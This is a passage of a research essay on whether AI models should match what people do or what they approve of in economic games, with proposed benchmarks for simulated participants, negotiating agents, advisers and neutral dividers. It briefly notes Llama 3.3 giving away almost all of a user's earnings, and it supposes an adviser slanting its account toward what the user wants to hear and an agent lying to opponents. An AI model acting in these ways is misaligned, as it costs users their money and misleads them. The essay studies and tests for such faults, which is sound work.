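The selfish agent learned to betray cooperators, but its other choices were not consistently selfish. It always cooperated as first player, even when its stated beliefs implied that this would earn less. With one set of payoffs, the expected value based on those beliefs was about 27 points for cooperation and about 50 for betrayal. The agent also rewarded trust more than half the time, which a selfish player would never do.

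Both agents chose wrongly as responders in the ultimatum game. When the other player proposed to keep 85 points and give the responder 15, accepting was better than rejecting, which left each player with 10. The selfish agent rejected this offer every time and the Kantian agent 98% of the time, while 81% of people accepted it. Examples from one game evidently did not teach either agent to apply its formula in other games.

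One formula describes a payoff-maximising player and the other a particular ethical theory, so neither is a human norm in the sense used here. But a developer could use the same method with Krupka and Weber's formula, training a model on choices that trade money against measured appropriateness. The developer would then set the norm weight explicitly. Given the results in the ultimatum game, the training should cover many games, and the developer should test the model on others.

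### Adding helpfulness without losing the human distribution

Ideally, a model used to simulate a population would follow instructions well but still give the range of answers people give. Shapira and colleagues call for training methods that do this, and they suspect that the loss of variety is built into current methods. They cite Xiao and colleagues, who found that standard feedback training favours the majority's preferences even more than the raters do. Preserving the full range would require replacing the usual penalty with one designed to keep the answers spread out.

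Other researchers work around the problem after training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* finds the problem in the probabilities that a post-trained model assigns to the next word, so asking the same question more often doesn't help. An existing method, verbalized sampling, has the model write out a probability for each possible answer, and a simulation can then draw from that list. The paper proposes another method, PPA, for cases where a single description can't replace separate answers.

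These methods can restore variety only if the model predicts people's behaviour correctly. For example, sampling from GPT-4's predicted gifts would produce far too many dictators who give everything away.

The reward-tilting formula suggests that a better solution is possible in principle. If the reward depended only on how clearly an answer was written, and answers were equally likely to be clear whatever the gift, training would scale the weight of every gift by the same factor. The gifts' probabilities would then stay the same, so the model would write more clearly without becoming more generous. In practice, raters judge the whole answer, and someone who disapproves of keeping all $10 is unlikely to overlook that because the answer is well written.

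## Choosing the benchmark for a given use

Training can move a model towards what people do or towards what they approve of, so developers and evaluators need to know which they want. The choice depends on what the model is for, because there are good arguments for both benchmarks, but most of them apply only to some uses.

### Matching what people do

The main attraction of behavioural data is that people's choices affect how much money they take home. A dictator who gives away $5 leaves with $5 less, while a rater who calls the gift appropriate loses nothing.

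However, people's choices don't show why they made them. Görges and Nosenzo give the example of women who work fewer hours than men. A norm against working mothers could explain this, but so could lower wages or a shortage of good childcare. A model that copies choices without the reasons behind them may go wrong when circumstances change. Even small changes can matter. Capraro and colleagues report that people cooperate at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it is called "the community game" or "the Wall Street game".

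Another argument is that people can easily deal with an AI that behaves as they do, because they are good at predicting each other. But predictability is mainly an argument for consistency, and it favours copying people only where nearly everybody does the same thing, such as driving on one side of the road. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) asked people what share of others would obey a rule that cost them money. The median guess was 60%, close to the actual rate. That was a prediction about a group, however, and an AI that copied the whole distribution of dictators would be hard to predict in any single game. The best guess would be that it gives nothing, which would be right only about 36% of the time. An AI that always gave half would be perfectly predictable to anyone who knew that it did.

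The case for using what people do as the benchmark is much stronger when a model stands in for participants in an experiment, because the model has to behave as they would, including when they behave badly.

For most other uses, the fact that people act in some way doesn't show that an AI should. Common behaviour is often sensible, and may reflect practical knowledge that raters overlook. But it also contains mistakes, which behaviour alone can't separate from what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same choices fit both a person who successfully pursues their preferences and a person with the opposite preferences who always acts against them. The choices don't rule out the second interpretation, and we reject it only because we already know something about people.

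An AI that copies human behaviour will also copy spite and self-dealing. Some responders refuse offers, destroying money to punish the proposer, and many dictators keep everything. A user may still be better off if their AI agent sometimes refuses, because selfish proposers will offer very little to an agent with a reputation for accepting anything. But this argument rests on the user's interests, and would apply just as well if human responders never refused.

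### Matching what people approve of

Appropriateness ratings measure what people hold each other to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an account by Brennan and colleagues in which the main function of norms is to entitle people to praise and blame each other. Somebody who gets $1 out of $10 from an AI can reasonably complain if the community considers that too little, even if many people would have given $1 themselves.

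One objection to using approval as the benchmark is that raters don't bear the cost of the behaviour they recommend, even if paying them can make them more honest about the norm.

In an experiment by Gächter and colleagues, for example, participants moved a circle across a screen while their money shrank over time. The stated rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost them about half of their money and helped nobody, and there was no penalty for crossing. Yet nearly 80% of raters, who earned money for judging the common view correctly, thought that people would find waiting very appropriate, and about 90% thought that people would find crossing inappropriate.

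This approval carried over into behaviour, since 58% of participants waited even after answering questions that made the cost clear. Like Krupka and Weber's dictators, they paid to follow a norm. But the experiment shows that a norm can form around a pointless rule. An AI agent with a perfect appropriateness score in this task would lose half of its user's money without benefiting anyone.

People can also share a mistaken belief about what others privately think. Görges and Nosenzo describe a study by Bursztyn and colleagues of young married men in Saudi Arabia. Nearly 90% of them considered it appropriate for women to work outside the home, but a large majority underestimated how many other men agreed. The Krupka–Weber task, which rewards predicting other people's answers, would probably reproduce this mistake. When the researchers told the men the true figures, they became more willing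 to help their wives look for work, and four months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

The remedy is to ask about personal norms as well and to be suspicious of any large gap between them and the injunctive ratings. This doesn't help when people sincerely approve of something unjust. Private opinions are not a safe alternative either, because people's preferences can adapt to oppressive conditions, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Defenders of the injunctive benchmark can reply that any replacement also comes from somebody's judgement, and that a survey at least makes clear whose. This reply is a good reason to publish the ratings, but it doesn't show that an AI should follow them.

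Norms also differ between groups and change over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that preference training fixes its standard when developers collect the data, while the world keeps changing. The problem is partly practical, and developers can reduce it by stating whose norms they are using and collecting new ratings regularly. It becomes a problem of principle when one decision affects two groups with different norms, because somebody has to decide how much each group's view counts.

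Finally, an agent that follows the norm for the dictator game may give away its user's money. Krupka and Weber's participants rated the choices of a person dividing a windfall with a stranger. If an agent selling a user's car gave half of the user's gain to the buyer, most people would probably call it disloyal rather than fair. This is an objection to using the wrong norm profile, and researchers can find a more suitable one by asking people how appropriate each action is for an agent with a particular job. The existing ratings of AI dividers are a start, but they don't cover sales or other negotiations.

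### What people do when the norms conflict

If people always followed either what others do or what others approve of when the two conflicted, that might guide the choice of benchmark. In the best-known experiment on this, *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) told dictators what most earlier participants had done, what most had said one should do, or both. Each message could point towards generosity or selfishness.

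When messages about what others did and what others thought one should do agreed, both kinds affected what dictators expected of others and what they gave. When the messages conflicted, Bicchieri and Xiao found that dictators' beliefs about what others chose predicted their own choices. Their beliefs about what others thought one should do had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for their beliefs about what others chose. The usual conclusion is that people stop following a norm when they see others break it.

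The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, point out that fair splits were equally common whether dictators heard that fairness was approved but rare or that it was common but not expected. This suggests that information about approval and information about behaviour had about equal influence. The claim that behaviour has more influence therefore depends on the dictators' stated beliefs, which may partly be excuses, since somebody who wants to keep the money has a reason to believe that others do the same.

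Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, report an experiment in which people distorted their beliefs about how common lying was. Participants had to judge whether most earlier participants had lied about a die roll to earn more. Among those who didn't know that they would soon get the same opportunity, 47% thought that most had lied, compared with 63% of those who did know. Participants did not distort their beliefs about whether most people approve of lying.

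Raihani and McAuliffe had about 1,200 Americans each divide $1 in a dictator game. Some read that most dictators give at least a certain amount, and others read a suggestion to give at least that amount. A control group read an irrelevant fact about people's ages.

| Message | Target | Odds of giving at least the target, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| What most dictators give | $0.20 | 1.1 times |
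| What most dictators give | $0.50 | 1.4 times |
| A suggestion to give | $0.20 | 1.7 times |
| A suggestion to give | $0.50 | 2.6 times |

Only the effects of the suggestions were clearly larger than chance. This seems to contradict Bicchieri and Xiao, but the suggestion apparently came from the experimenters, so some dictators may have just obeyed. Dictators also knew that the recipients saw the message. The comparison for the $0.50 target may overstate both effects because it used the less generous control group, in which 38% gave at least half, compared with 48% in the other.

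Other experiments give mixed results. *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms* (Human and Capraro, 2020) cites a study by Schram and Charness in which advice about what one should do affected dictators only when their choices were public. It also describes an experiment by Capraro and Rand in which participants mostly kept to their personal norm when they learned that others had acted differently.

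Human and Capraro tested how people choose when personal norms conflict with injunctive norms. Participants chose between equal payments for three people and a larger total that gave one of the others more. Calling the options "fair" and "unfair" raised the share of equal choices from 39% to 61%. The effect was smaller when participants also read that nine out of ten earlier participants considered the larger total morally right. They conclude that some people follow their personal norm and others the injunctive norm. But neither option cost the participants money, so the experiment shows little about what people do when a norm conflicts with their own interests.

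Gächter and colleagues come closest to measuring how many people respond in each way. They asked participants in the traffic light task whether they would wait in each of five situations. For one group, the situations differed in how many other people disapproved of crossing, and for another, in how many others waited.

| Response | When others' disapproval varied | When others' behaviour varied |
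|---|---|---|
| Always waited | 19% | 20% |
| Never waited | 29% | 34% |
| Waited once enough others disapproved or waited | 30% | 31% |
| No steady pattern | 22% | 15% |

The two kinds of information had similar effects. The share of participants who waited rose from 35% to 56% as reported disapproval went from rare to nearly universal, and from 29% to 56% as reported waiting did the same. This experiment did not set the two norms against each other, but it suggests why the other experiments' results differ from one another. People vary in how much their choices depend on others' views and behaviour, so small changes in the message or the participants could easily change which norm has the stronger effect.

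### Whether an AI should comply only when others do

Many people follow a norm only if others do. An AI need not copy this, and whether it should depends on why the norm is worth following. Some rules, such as driving on the right, are useful only because others follow them, and an AI should drop such a rule when everybody else does.

In the four-player public goods game described earlier, an agent that contributes all $10 when nobody else contributes leaves its user with $5 and each of the others with $15. A user might reasonably want the agent to contribute only if others do.

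By contrast, a rule against cheating protects the person who would lose money, and that person loses the same amount however common cheating is. In Bicchieri's terms, an AI that becomes dishonest whenever it sees dishonesty would be treating a moral norm as a social norm.

Such an AI might also help to destroy good norms. Gächter and colleagues let participants watch up to six others move before choosing whether to wait or cross. 77% waited when they had nobody to watch, but only 55% waited when they saw six others all cross. A single rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced waiting by about eight percentage points, whereas seeing everybody wait did not significantly increase it. In a separate experiment, seeing others cross made crossing seem less inappropriate.

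If millions of people saw an AI break a rule because others had broken it, even more people might break it too. The next survey would show less compliance and weaker disapproval, and a model trained on the new data would have even less reason to comply. The evidence comes from one artificial task, so nobody knows how large this effect would be. Still, the risk is a reason for an AI to keep following a worthwhile rule when others don't, at least if this doesn't expose its user to exploitation.

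### Standards beyond both norms

In his 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task in choosing values for AI is to find principles that people with different moral views could endorse as fair, rather than to discover the true morality. This test is stricter than the one for an injunctive norm, because a majority may approve of a rule that exploits a minority, even though the minority would have good reason to reject it.

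Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that abstract moral standards are hard to put into practice, and suggest starting with an AI's social role. An AI that does one narrow job should meet the standards for that job, while a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. In their view, a good assistant

- admits uncertainty about what the user wants
- helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer
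- respects the user's values and lets them change without manipulating them
- respects other people too, and may refuse to harm them.

They think much current training already works this way, whatever developers call it. When raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they apply a standard for assistants rather than report what they personally want. For example, a rater can recognise a helpful answer about tax law without any interest in the subject.

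Joel Leibo and colleagues also stress context in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), where they try to understand how people judge what is appropriate and why those judgements change. For example, what is appropriate for an AI that helps write comedy may be inappropriate for one that handles customer service. This suggests that no single norm profile can cover everything a general-purpose model does.

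Role standards leave open who decides what a good negotiator or assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on the standards. The Krupka–Weber task could supply some of the evidence if its question named the role. But it can't replace the negotiation, because it records the norms people already have, including unfair ones.

Developers' documents also rely on roles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing their interests. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI first, then those from developers, then those from users. Its models should follow users' instructions within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

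Both documents resemble an injunctive norm for a role, and neither makes average human behaviour the target. However, the companies wrote these standards themselves instead of measuring what a population approves of. A model could therefore follow its developer's document closely and still get a low appropriateness score, or the reverse. An evaluator who wants to know whether the public shares the company's standard would have to collect ratings for that role.

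### Four uses

The table gives a suggested benchmark for four common uses.

| Use | Benchmark | Whom to sample | Score to report | Main failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated participant | Descriptive norm | The population that the model stands in for | Descriptive distance, and the change when conditions change | A realistic average made up of unrealistic choices |
| Agent negotiating for a user | The user's aims, within limits from the injunctive norm for that role | Likely opponents who know they face an AI, and raters who judge the role | The user's average earnings, and the share of actions outside the limits | Giving away money without the user's consent |
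| Adviser | Accuracy about both norms | People in the user's situation and community | Descriptive distance of predicted behaviour, and average error of the predicted norm profile | Presenting what people approve of as what they do |
| Neutral divider | Injunctive norm | Disinterested raters from both parties' communities | Appropriateness score for each community | An average that hides one community's objections |

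#### A simulated participant

Suppose a researcher wants to use a model to predict whether people will share more in the bully game than in the standard dictator game. Krupka and Weber's dictators shared more in the bully game, but a model that always gives half would show no change, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that how the game is described doesn't matter. The model therefore has to match people in both games.

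The traffic light task would be a useful further test. A good simulation should include some participants who always wait, some who never do and some whose choice depends on what others do. If every simulated participant waited 55% of the time at random, the overall rate could look right, but the simulation would not show what happens when rule-breaking spreads. A base model or one trained on human choices may do better than an ordinary chatbot, but the researcher still has to check it against people.

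#### An agent negotiating for a user

An agent needs to predict how people behave, but it doesn't have to imitate them. In an invented example, an agent proposes how to divide $10 in an ultimatum game and knows how often people accept each offer.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | User's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |
| $2 | 50% | $4.00 |
| $3 | 75% | $5.25 |
| $4 | 95% | $5.70 |
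| $5 | 100% | $5.00 |

The best offer for a user who wants to earn as much as possible is $4. Always offering half would earn this user 70 cents less per game, and offering the minimum would earn $3.90 less. If the user prefers to offer half, the agent should do so. Generosity is a fault only when the agent gives away someone else's money without being asked to, as Llama 3.3 did when it gave up almost everything it could have earned.

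Earnings can't be the only score, because an agent could raise them by lying or by exploiting an opponent's confusion. The evaluator should ask people how acceptable such actions are for an agent in this role, and set a minimum rating before the test. The evaluator should also rule out actions that are clearly wrong, even if people approve of them.

An agent also needs a rule for decisions in which the other side has no power. Nothing in the table would stop it from keeping everything in a dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. Asking the user is sensible in such cases, since users with the same financial interests may have quite different views about sharing.

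#### An adviser

If a user asks how people divide $10 in a dictator game, a good adviser says that over a third give nothing and about one in six gives half, but that most people consider half the most appropriate gift. An adviser that says "most people give half" has confused what people approve of with what they do. One that reports only what people give is accurate but may mislead the user about what people approve of.

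Bicchieri and Dimant explain that people often take common behaviour as a sign of approval, but are less ready to infer from approval that people behave well. Information about common behaviour can do harm. Raihani and McAuliffe describe a study in an American national park where visitors who saw signs saying that many visitors had removed petrified wood were more likely to steal some.

Stating both what people do and what they approve of may prevent this. Bicchieri and Dimant describe a study in which households learned how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Those who had used less than average began to use more. When the message also included a smiling face as a sign of approval, their use stayed low. An adviser can likewise report that many people keep everything and that most people disapprove of it.

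Besides checking these predictions, the evaluator should vary the user's goal. The model's recommendation should change when the goal switches from being fair to earning as much as possible, but its description of how other people behave should stay the same. If the description changes too, it is probably skewed toward what the user wants to hear.

#### A neutral divider

An AI acting as a neutral divider has no user to favour, so the natural starting point is what people approve of. The raters should have no stake in the outcome, because a stake can bias their judgement. In a trust game by Xiao and Bicchieri, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equality and reciprocity required different actions, and participants tended to support whichever principle favoured them.

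Suppose two business partners have earned $10 together, and one did 70% of the work. Their communities disagree about whether to reward work or share equally. The ratings here are invented.

| Division (harder worker's share first) | Community A | Community B | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| $7 and $3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

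The last two divisions have the same average rating, but only the $6 and $4 split has clear approval from both communities. Comparing each division's lower rating and choosing the division where it is highest is itself a moral decision, and it gives a small community as much weight as a large one. This rule fits the emphasis in Gabriel and in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on standards that people with different values can accept. An evaluator who prefers another rule should say so and still report both communities' ratings.

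People sometimes approve of a procedure as well as an outcome. In an ultimatum game by Bicchieri and Chavez, also described in the encyclopedia, proposers could split $10 equally, keep $8, or let a coin flip decide between these two divisions. Most participants expected others to consider both the equal split and the coin flip fair. But when responders couldn't tell whether a proposer had used the coin, proposers most often chose to keep $8. If an AI divides money by a random draw, both parties should therefore be able to check the draw.

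The evaluator should also swap the parties' names and the order in which they present their cases, while keeping the facts the same. If this changes the division, the model is not neutral, even if its appropriateness score is high.
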